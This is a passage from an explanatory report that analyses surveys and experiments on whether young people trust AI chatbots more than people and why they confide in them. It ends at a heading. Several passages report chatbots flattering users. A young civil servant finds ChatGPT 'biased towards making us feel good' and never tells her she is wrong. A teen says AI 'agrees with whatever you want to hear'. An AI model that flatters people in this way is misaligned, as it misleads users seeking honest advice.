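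The question is about trust in accuracy, and choosing the chatbot takes fairly little trust, because "a human" could be a professor or a classmate. Most people don't know the year of the Treaty of Utrecht, and a chatbot can usually give it correctly, so choosing the chatbot is often sensible. Someone who chooses it may still believe their chemistry teacher over ChatGPT when the two disagree.

At least one headline soon omitted the qualification about facts. On 24 September, the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported that half of young people trust AI more than they trust humans, in *نصف الشباب يثقون في الذكاء الاصطناعي أكثر من ثقتهم في البشر* (2026), though its opening sentence specified that this was for checking information. Werdmuller published the trust headline 19 days later, about a different survey in a different country. Anyone who saw both headlines could easily have thought that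 the second confirmed the first, but the first was based on a question about facts and the second on a question about speaking freely.

Young Europeans' trust in AI's accuracy may be growing. *Do European Gen Z Trust AI Chatbots?* reports on a survey of Europeans aged 13 to 24 by the youth research company YPulse. Compared with a year earlier, fewer of them trust real people and search engines more than AI for accurate information. Hardly any trust social media most. YPulse's summary gives the direction of the change but not its size, which could be small.

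Young adults can also trust AI while knowing that it makes mistakes. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain, studied people aged 18 to 40 who own investments or are considering them. Investment Week's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media* (2026) reports that 56% of them trust AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. But 73% know that AI can give inaccurate information. If both percentages describe the same group, at least 29% trust AI and know it can be wrong, because 56 and 73 add up to 29 more than 100. This is reasonable, and most people view newspapers and doctors the same way.

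Teenagers' answers vary widely by task when a survey specifies the task and the people AI is being compared with. For *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center asked American teens whether today's AI would do better or worse than "people whose job it is" at several tasks. For teaching a skill, 34% thought AI would do better and 26% thought it would do worse. For hiring decisions, 15% thought AI would do better and 47% thought it would do worse. Boys were more likely than girls to favour AI at teaching (37% to 31%), which resembles the difference seen for young men in England.

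Gallup found even less trust when it asked about finished work. Its 2026 poll covered more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29. Gizmodo's *Gen Z’s Use of AI Is Plateauing as Youth Feel Less Hopeful* reports that 69% would rather trust work done entirely by humans, 28% work done with some help from AI, and 3% work done entirely by AI. That 3% and the English 47% both compare trust in AI with trust in humans, but many people already use machines to look up facts, while "work" could mean an essay, a legal contract or a bridge design. Gallup also offered an option for people and AI together, which probably attracted many respondents who see some use in AI.

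### Trusting AI more than a person

The 6% comes from research for OnSide, an English charity that develops youth centres. YouGov surveyed 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 in England online in August and September 2025. OnSide's *Generation Isolation* (2025) reports that 39% of them had turned to AI chatbots for advice, support or company.

AFP's *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (2025) reported that just 6% of those who speak to chatbots trust them more than a real person. Fox's *Teenagers turn to chatbots as they find it easier than talking* lists the 6% among several reasons for using AI instead of asking a human, which suggests that the figure didn't come from a direct question about whom they trust more. The most common reason was that AI was quicker (51%), followed by it being fun (35%) and easier than talking to a real person (19%). Around 9% felt embarrassed or awkward talking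 to an adult. The percentages add up to well over 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one reason.

The 6% comes from young people choosing reasons from a list, and a direct question about trust would probably have produced a higher figure, though it's hard to guess how much higher. A girl who trusts ChatGPT more than she trusts her classmates, but uses it mainly because it replies at once, might tick only "quicker". Still, the 6% shows that few young people think of greater trust as one of their reasons for going to a chatbot. Most seem to go for convenience.

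The base also needs some care. OnSide's own page says that 6% of "young people" trust AI more than a real person, while AFP limits the figure to those who talk to chatbots. The other results suggest that AFP is right. If 51% of all young people had given speed as a reason for turning to AI instead of a person, more would have given a reason for doing it than had done it, since only 39% had turned to a chatbot for advice, support or company. If the 6% is a share of that 39%, then:

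0.39 × 0.06 ≈ 0.02

That is about 2% of young people in England. OnSide's wording makes the group look almost three times as large because, like the trust headline, it doesn't say which young people the percentage is based on.

*A Startling Proportion of Teens Now Prefer Talking to AI*, an American article by Harrison Dupré, covered the same survey under a stronger headline. It opened with the 19% who found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person, a group that makes up about 7% of all the young people surveyed. It also reported that 61% had never gone to chatbots over humans for advice or support, so it is debatable whether the proportion is startling.

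American teenagers don't seem to put much trust in chatbots designed for company either. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, presented a survey of 1,060 teens and described their trust in AI companions as "limited". Robb said older teens were more sceptical. If scepticism keeps growing with age, the high school students behind the 48% figure are a poor guide to people in their twenties.

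### Preferring to talk to AI

Surveys about preference and closeness give higher numbers than OnSide's 6%, but most are well below half. The Independent's *‘I would rush home to speak to ChatGPT’* (2026) reported in June that one in four people aged 18 to 29 would rather talk to AI than to a real person. The Marmalade Trust, a British loneliness charity, commissioned the survey of 2,000 people. The article doesn't name the polling company or give the fieldwork dates, so the sample is hard to judge.

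A 22-year-old civil servant in the same article is a good example of someone who prefers a chatbot without fully trusting it. She used to rush home to ask ChatGPT whether her feelings about friends and family were "correct", but eventually realised that it never made her think she was wrong and was "biased towards making us feel good". She could have been in the quarter who would rather talk to AI for part of that period, but she later had doubts about what it told her.

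Among adults under 30 in a 2026 YouGov survey of Americans, 18% said they had an ongoing personal friendship with a chatbot, compared with 10% of all adults. Nearly a quarter (23%) had told an AI about a problem or secret they had never shared with a human, and 18% had hidden the extent of their AI use from a partner or family member. The question about secrets measures what people have done, and one instance is enough to count, so many of the 23% could still tell their friends nearly everything.

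Elon University's survey is more useful for separating trust from disclosure, because the same people answered questions about both. YouGov interviewed 1,000 American "AI companion users" for it between 18 and 22 May 2026. *The Rise of AI Companions* defines these users broadly, as adults who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one purpose on a list that runs from romantic chat to amusing themselves. They make up 27% of American adults who use the internet, and over a third of those aged 18 to 29. The respondents were adults of all ages, so their percentages can't be used as estimates for high school students.

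Of these users, 73% said they were open and honest when they chatted with AI, and 58% felt comfortable sharing their true thoughts and feelings with it. But only 46% had "complete" or "a lot of" trust in its information and advice, and 31% had that much trust that their conversations were private and confidential. Thirty-six percent agreed that AI cared about their well-being.

At least 42% of these users were open with a chatbot without having a lot of trust that it would keep their secrets, because even if everyone in the 31% was also open and honest, that leaves 73 − 31 = 42%. They may have had a little trust, since the 31% counts only the two highest levels. But like the 16-year-old in the previous section, they spoke freely without much of the trust that the headline would attribute to them.

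Elon also asked users whether they would generally rather have a conversation with AI or with friends or family. Only 11% chose AI, while 59% chose friends and family and 27% valued both similarly. Yet 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, so at least 28% of the users surveyed had done this without preferring conversation with AI.

If the 27% who answered "both similarly" had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the share for AI would have risen from 11% to about 25%, the same as the Marmalade Trust's figure. The two populations differ too much for this to explain the British result, but it shows that a middle option can change a figure substantially even when nobody's opinion has changed, so the answer choices behind the 48% figure matter too.

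### Who they turn to

The Pew survey of 1,458 teens by McClain and colleagues is the best source on what American teenagers use chatbots for. It found that 57% of all teens had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Only 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The margin of error is 3.3 points.

These are shares of all teens, while the 48% figure is a share of chatbot users. Since 64% of the teens used chatbots, the share of users who had sought emotional support or advice was:

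0.12 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.19

If Knight's students were similar, at most 19% of the users among them had gone to a chatbot for emotional support, while 48% felt freer to speak to one. At least three in five of the students who felt freer (29 of the 48 percentage points) would then never have gone to a chatbot for emotional support. That fits the possibility that many students were thinking of opinions, not personal troubles.

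But Thorn, an American nonprofit that works to protect children from sexual abuse online, got a very different result when it asked a broader question about personal matters. In 2025 it found that 29% of minors had turned to a chatbot or AI companion about sensitive or personal topics. For 21%, this included advice about romantic feelings. A teenager who asks ChatGPT whether a text message sounds too keen would probably say yes to Thorn's question, but might not describe the reply as emotional support. As a share of users, calculated in the same way, Thorn's figure is about 45%, nearly as high as Knight's 48%. So most of the students who felt freer with a chatbot may well have discussed something personal with one, even if few had gone to it in distress.

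OnSide's 39% is higher still because it combines advice, support and company in one figure, so comparing it with Pew's 12% doesn't show that English teenagers are three times as dependent on chatbots as American ones.

In the Pew survey, 21% of Black teens had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with about one in ten Hispanic or White teens. This fits Ipsos' finding that Black young adults have a harder time speaking without consequences. But Black teens were also more likely than White teens to use chatbots for schoolwork, news and casual conversation, so at least part of the gap could come from their using chatbots more.

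*Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 teenagers that Google published in November. Two-thirds used AI at least a couple of times a week, and 18% chatted to it "as a friend". But over 80% would turn to their parents about problems such as cyberbullying or privacy.

Google sells AI products to families and wants parents to feel relaxed about them, so it had some reason to emphasize that result. The question was also about problems online, where parents can take practical steps such as contacting a school or helping to close an account. We can't infer from it whom teenagers would talk to about a quarrel with their parents. Even so, the result is evidence that most teenagers expect their parents to help them when something goes wrong, which is close to what trust in goodwill means.

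Opinium surveyed a smaller sample of 2,018 British children aged 8 to 17 in November 2025 for the *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report* (2026). The charity Childnet, which published the report, led the design of the study. According to Rojas, 14% of teens used AI to discuss topics they couldn't talk about with anyone else, while 41% thought their peers relied heavily on AI for emotional support. Perhaps teens are embarrassed to admit their own use, or perhaps media coverage leads them to overestimate their peers' use.

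### How 47%, 48% and 6% can all be sound

A boy might check historical dates with ChatGPT because his friends don't know them, and he might find it less embarrassing to tell a chatbot about a girl he likes than to tell anyone at school. If a pollster asked why he went to a chatbot for advice, he might choose "quicker". He would then count towards the 47% and the 48% but not the 6%, without contradicting himself. A population with many boys like him could produce all three results.

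The table gives the main figures with the people and questions behind them.

| Survey and sponsor | Who answered | Fieldwork | Base | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, for the Seldon–Bunting report | England, 11–24, more than 4,000 | August 2026 | All respondents | Would trust AI over a human to check a fact | 47% |
| Knight–Ipsos, for the Knight Foundation | US high school students | Published October 2026 | Chatbot users | Feel more free to speak to chatbots than to people in their lives | 48% |
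| YouGov, for OnSide | England, 11–18, 5,035 | August–September 2025 | Those who turned to AI instead of a person | Trusting AI more than people, as a reason for using it | 6% |
| Marmalade Trust | UK, 18–29, 2,000 | Reported June 2026 | All respondents | Would rather talk to AI than a real person | About 25% |
| YouGov | US adults under 30 | 2026 | All adults under 30 | Have told AI a problem or secret never shared with a human | 23% |
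| YouGov, for Elon University | US adults of all ages, 1,000 | May 2026 | AI companion users | Would rather converse with AI than with friends or family | 11% |
| Ipsos, for Pew | US, 13–17, 1,458 | September–October 2025 | All teens | Have used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Google | UK teenagers, more than 6,000 | Published November 2026 | All respondents | Would turn to parents about problems such as cyberbullying | Over 80% |
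| Gallup | US, 14–29, more than 1,500 | 2026 | All respondents | Would trust work done entirely by AI | 3% |

The 47% and the 48% are close by coincidence. If the same people had answered both questions, the two groups could have overlapped almost completely or not at all, because 47% and 48% add up to less than 100%.

Among all respondents, including those who don't use chatbots, the shares are 47% for checking a fact, roughly a third for feeling freer to speak, and about 2% for turning to AI because they trust it more. The surveys covered different countries and ages, so the exact gaps mean little, but the order is plausible. Believing a chatbot about a date takes less trust than preferring it as a confidant, and most people who do confide in one have reasons other than trusting it more.

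Only the 47% supports a headline that uses the word "trust", and that headline has to mention facts. YouGov's 6% is a weaker reply to the trust headline than it seems, because the question was about reasons. Elon's finding about companion users is probably a better reply, because they already use chatbots for social or personal purposes. Of these users, 59% prefer to talk to friends and family, and only 11% prefer to talk to AI.

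### Using AI without approving of it

Young Americans' opinion of AI has worsened while their use of it has stayed high. Gizmodo reports that use among Gallup's respondents was about the same in 2026 as in 2025. Over that year, the share who felt excited about AI fell by 14 percentage points and the share who felt hopeful fell by nine, while the share who felt angry rose by nine. About four in ten felt anxious in both years. Fewer respondents believed that AI speeds up work (56%, down 10 points) or helps people learn faster (46%, down 7).

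Pew found something similar among adults, according to *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* (Sheera, 2026). Only 16% of Americans think AI will make society better. Young adults are the least convinced, although they use AI the most, and more than one in three expect it to have a negative impact on them personally.

Sheera's headline goes further than those results. Young adults as a group use AI more than older people and like it less, but in Gallup's data the heaviest users among young people like it most. Among those who used AI daily, 38% were hopeful about it and 28% anxious, while among those who didn't use it, 2% were hopeful and 60% anxious. The age groups differ in many ways besides AI use. For example, someone aged 24 has more reason than someone aged 64 to worry about AI taking entry-level jobs.

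In August 2026, TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reported on a study in which nearly half of young people expected AI to harm their careers. They were also suspicious of the people who run AI companies. "Trust" has yet another meaning in that headline, because a student can distrust an executive's promises about the job market and still ask the company's chatbot to explain photosynthesis.

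Among teenagers in the Pew survey, 15% also expected AI to have a negative impact on them over the next 20 years, while 26% expected a negative impact on society. Another 36% expected AI to benefit them, and teenagers were much more positive about their own future with AI than the young adults in Pew's other survey.

People who distrust a chatbot's answers don't always use it carefully. Opinium surveyed 1,000 university students in Britain in April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), and 77% of them used AI at least a few times a month. Among those who used it for their studies, 89% had run into problems, most commonly errors and invented sources, according to Educate Magazine's *Only one in five say education prepares young people for AI future*. But only 43% usually or always checked the output before using it. If the 89% and 43% have the same base, at least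 46% had run into problems and still didn't usually check.

Those students act as if they trust AI more than they do, most likely because checking takes time and many mistakes have only minor consequences for them. Adults are fairly similar. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that people worried about privacy and whether they could trust AI, but half used it every week.

The unfavourable opinions in the Gallup and Pew surveys therefore don't cast doubt on the 48% figure, but they make it harder to interpret as a sign of general trust in AI.

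In YPulse's research, 81% of Europeans aged 13 to 24 said that AI has a more positive than negative impact on the world, up seven points in a year. Young Europeans may be more optimistic about AI than young Americans, but YPulse asked people to weigh good against bad, while Gallup asked about emotions. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel anxious about it.

### Which comparisons over time are valid?

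A change between two surveys is meaningful only if the pollster asked the same kind of people the same question in much the same way, as Gallup did in 2025 and 2026. If both samples had about 1,500 people, the margin of error for a change between them is at most about 3.6 points before weighting. The 14-point fall in excitement and the nine-point changes in hope and anger are all too large to be chance.

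The ONS, Britain's national statistics office, has asked adults more than once whether AI will benefit them. The share who disagreed rose from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who agreed hardly changed, from 38% to 36%, while the undecided share fell from 47% to 37%. The rise in disagreement therefore seems to reflect mostly a fall in the share who were undecided, rather than in the share who agreed. These figures cover adults of all ages, so they can't show whether young people in particular have become more negative.

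The figures of 6% in 2025 and 47% in 2026 don't show how much trust in AI changed among young people in England, because the questions, age ranges and bases differ. For the next edition of OnSide's study, *Generation Isolation* (2026), YouGov surveyed 3,944 people aged 11 to 18, but the key findings contain no new figure for trust in AI compared with people.

Figures for AI use have the same problem. Pew found that 64% of American teens used chatbots in autumn 2025. Only weeks later, Childnet found that 97% of British children aged 8 to 17 used AI tools. "AI tools" is a wider category than "chatbots", so most of the gap probably comes from the wording.

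YPulse found that fewer Europeans now trust real people more than AI for accurate information. This is the closest thing to a valid trend in young people's trust in AI relative to people. No comparable series exists for the 48% figure.

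## Why would a young person speak more freely to a chatbot than to a person?

Young people probably speak more freely to a chatbot mostly because nobody they know is on the other end. No one can think less of them, repeat what they said or feel weighed down by it. Experiments with adults support the part about being judged, but the evidence on teenagers comes almost entirely from what they say about themselves in surveys and interviews. Chatbots are also always available and usually kind, which helps explain why young people go back to them. Some young people have nobody else to talk to, but most have at least one close friend.

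### From ELIZA to virtual interviewers

People confided in computers long before computers could hold a real conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA did not understand anything users typed. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* explains that programs of that period followed simple rules of syntax and substitution. A user who typed that she was unhappy might get back a question about how long she had been unhappy.

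In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested saving everyone's conversations so he could look at them, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. These are anecdotes, and they include no comparison with a human listener. But people can't have opened up to ELIZA for useful advice, because it had none to offer, and they clearly minded a person reading their conversations more than they minded the machine.

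In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested this idea in a 2014 experiment at the University of Southern California. They recruited 239 adults through the classified-ads site Craigslist for a health-screening interview with a "virtual human", an animated interviewer that talked with them on a screen. They told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, and others that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. Separately, they varied who was really in control, so some people who believed they were talking to a computer had a human operator, and some who believed a person was in control were talking to a computer.

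Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal information and made less effort to look good. Whether a person or a computer was actually in control made no difference to either. The journal version of the study, quoted in Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, also measured behaviour and found that these participants showed sadness more intensely and that observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

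The final analysis had 77 people in each group. With groups that small, a difference has to be at least roughly a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) to be statistically significant, so the measured effects weren't trivial. But the researchers excluded 85 of the 239 participants, at least 55 of them because they answered incorrectly when asked who controlled the interviewer. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways, for example if suspicious people found one story harder to believe than the other.

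A bigger limitation here is that nobody in the experiment talked to a friend or a parent. Both groups talked to the same animated figure, but only one group thought a stranger was watching. The result therefore shows that adults open up more when they think no person is listening, but not that they would rather confide in a computer than in a friend or a parent.

Young people may speak more freely to a chatbot partly for the same reason that people speak more freely on an anonymous form, so the effect may not require a computer. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique in which respondents write their answer to a sensitive question and seal it in an envelope. They answer more honestly than when they tell the interviewer directly, although they know that somebody will read the answer later. An earlier meta-analysis, which pooled many studies, found that people also disclose more on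 computerized questionnaires than in traditional formats, especially about things that are illegal, unethical or stigmatized.

### Experiments in which the machine had no advantage

In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published an experiment in which 98 people talked about either facts or feelings on an online chat platform. A person wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that those who thought they had confided in a chatbot got as many emotional, relational and psychological benefits as those who thought they had confided in a person. Talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts, whether participants believed their partner was a chatbot or a person.

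If being safe from judgement made confiding in a chatbot much more valuable, people who thought they were talking to one should have benefited more. But with 98 people split evenly, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations, so it doesn't prove that confiding in a chatbot and confiding in a person are equally beneficial. It also focused more on what people gained from disclosing than on what made them willing to disclose.

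In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017), Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2014 study, interviewed American service members who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. The service members reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on either the military's official health form or an anonymous version of it. In a second, larger sample, the advantage over the anonymous form was not statistically significant, so a virtual interviewer may add only a little once people are anonymous.

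A chatbot's design also affects how much people disclose. The review *From robots to chatbots* lists an experiment in which people in a counselling session disclosed less when the chatbot had a visual interface, perhaps because it seemed more like someone looking at them. Results are mixed for chatbots that "disclose" things about themselves. Research cited in *When AI chatbots understand emotions* found that this made users more willing to disclose in return. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites similar successes, but also a study in which even a chatbot's deep disclosures did not create intimacy.

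People don't automatically tell machines more than they tell each other. Even among the American AI companion users in Elon University's survey, only 39% had told AI things they wouldn't tell other people.

### No fear of being judged

Teenagers describe much the same thing that the 2014 experiment found in adults. The most detailed interviews are in *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), for which Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving spoke with 30 people aged 14 to 22 that spring. Nineteen were high school students in focus groups, some of whom didn't use chatbots for emotional support. The other 11 did, and were interviewed individually. One girl asked a chatbot questions about her body because she didn't feel judged when it was "just me and a chatbot".

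The researchers deliberately included a large share of LGBTQ+ young people and young people of colour, and some participants were firmly opposed to using AI this way. The interviews help identify young people's reasons, but they can't show how common each one is.

Adults give the same reason, fear of being judged, and it evidently applies to much more than deep secrets. CNTI's *Interviewees see AI chatbots as fast, easy, personalized, customizable and friendly* reports on interviews with regular chatbot users in the United States and India. Several liked being able to ask questions that other people might find stupid or boring. One had used Microsoft's Copilot to navigate a confusing website and didn't think they would admit to a human that they couldn't figure it out.

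Teenagers' beliefs about chatbots may also make it easier to speak freely to them. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) reports that 56% of teenagers aged 13 to 18 believe AI companions can think or understand, while 77% say AI companions can't feel. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 33% believe both. To them, a chatbot can follow a story about a humiliating date but can't be shocked or disappointed by it.

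When surveys let young people choose their reasons from a list, though, judgement does not rank very high. The table compares the OnSide survey with the American survey by Common Sense Media that Robb presented. The American figures come from Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*.

| Reason | Common Sense Media: why teens use AI companions | OnSide: why young people use AI instead of a person |
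|---|---|---|
| Fun or entertainment | 30% | 35% |
| Always available, or quicker | 17% | 51% |
| No judgement, or embarrassment with adults | 14% | 9% |
| Easier than talking to a real person | 9% | 19% |

This does not necessarily contradict the interviews, because both surveys asked why young people use AI, not why they feel free to speak to it. A boy might open a chatbot because he is bored and only then notice that he can say anything without anyone laughing at him.

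Thorn found that minors turned to AI more than twice as often after an online sexual interaction as after bullying, which fits the fear of judgement better. Bullying can be humiliating, but an online sexual encounter is probably harder to mention to a parent. The older research on questionnaires also found the largest effects for stigmatized subjects. This explanation is only an inference, because Thorn's survey didn't directly ask for reasons.

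### No gossip

Some of the young people Hopelab interviewed worried mainly that a friend, even a sympathetic one, might tell someone else. A young woman who described herself as not very trusting said she was comfortable telling AI "literally anything", because it isn't a person who could use her business against her. Another participant thought they could simply delete a ChatGPT log.

Phones have probably made embarrassment worse. A high school student told Alison Lee, a researcher at the Rithm Project, a nonprofit concerned with human connection in the age of AI, that nobody dances at prom anymore because someone might film them looking stupid and the whole school would see it. A chatbot also has no side to take in a quarrel. One girl asked AI about a huge fight with her best friend because she didn't want anyone else to take sides. Both stories appear in The 74's *Young people turn to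 AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’*.

The closest thing to an experimental test is the study by Cox and colleagues, in which some people felt more comfortable with the forgetful chatbot, which couldn't later repeat what they had said. But because the study compared two chatbots, it can't show how much fear of gossip contributes to the difference between talking to a chatbot and talking to a classmate.

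*Me Myself and AI* (2025), a British survey by Autonomy, found that half of 18- to 24-year-olds were comfortable discussing their mental health with a confidential AI companion, but only a quarter trusted their AI companion "completely" or "quite a bit". The word "confidential" may have reassured some who would be warier of the chatbots they actually use. Still, the gap again suggests that many young people will open up to an AI they don't much trust, as long as they expect the conversation to stay private.

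Some adults CNTI interviewed worried about leaks and left out identifying details, while others entered their full names, dates of birth and medical documents.

### Not wanting to be a burden

Some young people turn to chatbots out of consideration for their friends. One young adult in Hopelab's interviews had been telling a friend about problems with a partner until the friend went through a breakup and couldn't bear to hear about conflicts. The young adult switched to a chatbot "out of respect". Another said that "you don't want to trauma dump all over your friends". Both held back because they thought their troubles would hurt the listener, not because they feared being judged or exposed.

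This may explain the headline *Teens Turn to AI Believing It's Less Risky than Opening up*, which AccuTrain, a company that trains teachers, published in November 2026. The article cited a story in The 74, an American education news site, about a new survey. That was probably the Rithm Project's survey of 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24, published in March 2026 as *Youth, AI, and the Relationships That Shape Them*. None of the results in The 74's story is a rating of risk, so "less risky" seems to be an interpretation, though a reasonable one if the risk includes annoying people or exhausting their patience.

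The Rithm Project sorted its respondents by how they used AI. About 28% used it rarely or never, 39% mainly for practical tasks, 18% for personal support and 15% to talk to AI characters. Among those who used it for personal support, the researchers distinguished "social processors" from "private processors". Social processors treat AI as one source of help among several. Private processors use it as a substitute because they feel they can't bring their problems to the people around them.

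Social processors and private processors both say they have lots of friends. But most social processors always have someone to turn to, while only 7% of private processors do, according to *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* by Freeland Fisher, who advised on the study. A teenager can evidently have an active social life and still feel unable to bother anyone in it.

Kashyap Rajesh, a student who consulted on the report, told The 74 that the number of friends, the size of the social circle and even loneliness barely predict dependence on AI. Feeling like a burden, unable to be oneself or without anyone to turn to predicts it much better. A 24-year-old man in the study went back to AI after noticing that people "got tired of me complaining about the same thing".

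The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so the results show correlation and not causation, as Ruston (2026) points out in *Are Teens Choosing AI Over Human Connection?* Feeling like a burden could lead people to chatbots, but relying on a chatbot could also leave them out of practice at asking friends for help, or depression could cause both the feeling and the reliance. The researchers were also predicting dependent use, but a student can speak freely to a chatbot without depending on it.

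LGBTQ+ respondents don't fit this explanation. The Rithm Project's *It’s there when people aren’t* reports that they were more likely than others to feel like a burden and to feel they had no one to turn to, but had the lowest rates of nearly every high-risk AI behaviour in the survey. They were also more likely to avoid AI on principle (34%, against 13.5% of other young people). So people who feel like a burden may still not rely on a chatbot if they object to the technology.

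The Rithm survey may help explain Werdmuller's remark that people from low-income backgrounds were more likely than most to feel freer with chatbots. In the survey, 57% of young people from low-income households felt like a burden to others, compared with 42% from high-income ones, and only 34% felt a strong sense of belonging at school, compared with 62%. But young people from low-income households were also far less likely to use AI at all. Those who do use it may be unusually keen on it, which could produce the same pattern even if feeling like a burden played no part.

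### Always available

A chatbot is available at any hour. One young woman in Hopelab's interviews asked ChatGPT at four in the morning how to manage stress. Another turned to it before people because she didn't want to wait two or three days for a call or text back. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, quotes a 15-year-old British girl from research by Ofcom, the communications regulator. She would ask AI whether a pain in her side was serious because she didn't want to die, and at her age the alternative might be waking a parent.

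Chatbots are clearly quick, and speed was by far the most common reason in the OnSide survey. But speed better explains why young people go to a chatbot than why they speak freely once they are there. Search engines and bus timetables are always available too, but that alone doesn't lead people to confide in them.

Availability could still lead to openness through habit. Rajesh described young people who start by using AI for essays and interview preparation, then ask for help with a text message, and are soon discussing a breakup. He said that using AI "just keeps feeling easier than the alternative". This is plausible, but it would take a study that follows the same people over time to show how many progress this way. Lee also told The 74 that story after story began with a sudden moment of need, such as not getting asked to a school dance, which differs from the gradual progression Rajesh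 described.

### Warm replies and useful advice

According to a well-known theory in psychology, people feel closer to someone when they reveal something personal and the response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* applies this theory to chatbots. The theory depends on how the response comes across to the person who opened up, so a chatbot doesn't need to care about someone to make them feel closer to it.

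One of Hopelab's participants, a young woman, said her best friend sometimes treated her worries as a joke, but with AI she felt she didn't have to hide anything. Another, a Black young woman, talked to ChatGPT about microaggressions (small everyday slights, in this case about race) because her best friend at the time was white and wouldn't have understood. ChatGPT replied as if it had been through the same thing. Hopelab also cites a Common Sense Media survey in which one in four of the young people who discussed social and emotional challenges with AI sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do.

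The experimental evidence that warmth encourages disclosure is weaker than the evidence that the absence of an audience does. In a study listed in *From robots to chatbots*, people rated a chatbot more highly when its feedback responded to what they had said than when it was generic, but higher ratings don't show that they disclosed more. Lucas and colleagues suggested that rapport was why service members told the virtual interviewer more than they wrote on an anonymous form, but that difference was uncertain in their second sample. In the 2014 experiment, both groups met the same friendly interviewer, so warmth can't explain why those who thought it was automated were less afraid.

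Chatbots seem warm partly because they agree with users, and teenagers notice this. A girl in Hopelab's interviews said that AI "agrees with whatever you want to hear" and asked why anyone would talk to somebody who might disagree. This sycophancy can make a chatbot pleasant to confide in but worse at giving advice.

Others went to chatbots because they thought the advice was better. When a boy was nervous before an important soccer game, a chatbot gave him specific steps for calming down, while his father just told him to focus on the game. A young woman called ChatGPT's advice "fantastic" compared with people's because she thought it included coping mechanisms that people don't know. Another used it as a neutral judge when her friends were likely to take her side.

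These cases come closest to supporting the headline about trust, since the young people involved trust a chatbot's advice more than that of particular people, at least on some subjects. But one participant who found ChatGPT more thorough than people still thought people were better at warmth, honesty and closeness.

### Nobody else to talk to

For some young people, a chatbot makes up for a lack of people to talk to. Hopelab spoke to a young adult who was estranged from their family and had few adults to ask for advice. In the Rithm survey, 51% of those who used AI characters felt they had no one to turn to, the highest share in any group. YouthREX's *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that, in another survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, the heaviest users of AI included those who had experienced bullying, put-downs from their parents or violence at home. But these most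 dependent users made up only 9% of the young people who used AI.

Education Week (2026) describes a survey of children in which those who used AI daily were more likely to feel lonely, and lonely children were more likely to use it to practise conversations. The survey can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. A child who rehearses a conversation with a chatbot may also be preparing to talk to someone rather than giving up on people.

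The best evidence against isolation as the main cause is a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, described in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026). Only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those also got help from friends, family or professional services. About two-thirds still wanted more support, so the help they got from people apparently wasn't enough.

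American figures are much higher. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of those aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because that wording covers an ordinary bad day, while "mental health support" suggests something more serious. Most of the American users hadn't told anyone about it. Plenty of teenagers with loving families keep things from them, so this secrecy doesn't mean they were alone. In a survey of high school students reported by Futurism, over a third found it easier to talk to AI than to their parents.

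Gallup's 2026 study of more than 16,000 young people in several countries gives a rough limit on how much isolation can explain. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship and 33% had an AI companion, as reported by Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. At least 26% must therefore have had both. Suppose that Knight's students were similar, that 64% of them used chatbots, and that every student in the friendless 7% used one and felt freer with it than with people. Their share of the chatbot users would be:

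0.07 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.11

Even then, they would account for only 11 of the 48 percentage points. The other 37 would come from students who have a strong friendship and still find a chatbot easier to talk to than the people in their lives.

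## Do chatbots deserve the trust that young people place in them?

Chatbots deserve a good deal of trust on everyday facts and much less on who was right in a quarrel. The best models of autumn 2026 can answer many difficult questions, but some of them often guess when they don't know. Chatbots also tend to side with the user. A chatbot won't repeat a secret to classmates, but the company that runs it usually keeps a record of the conversation.

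### How often are chatbots right?

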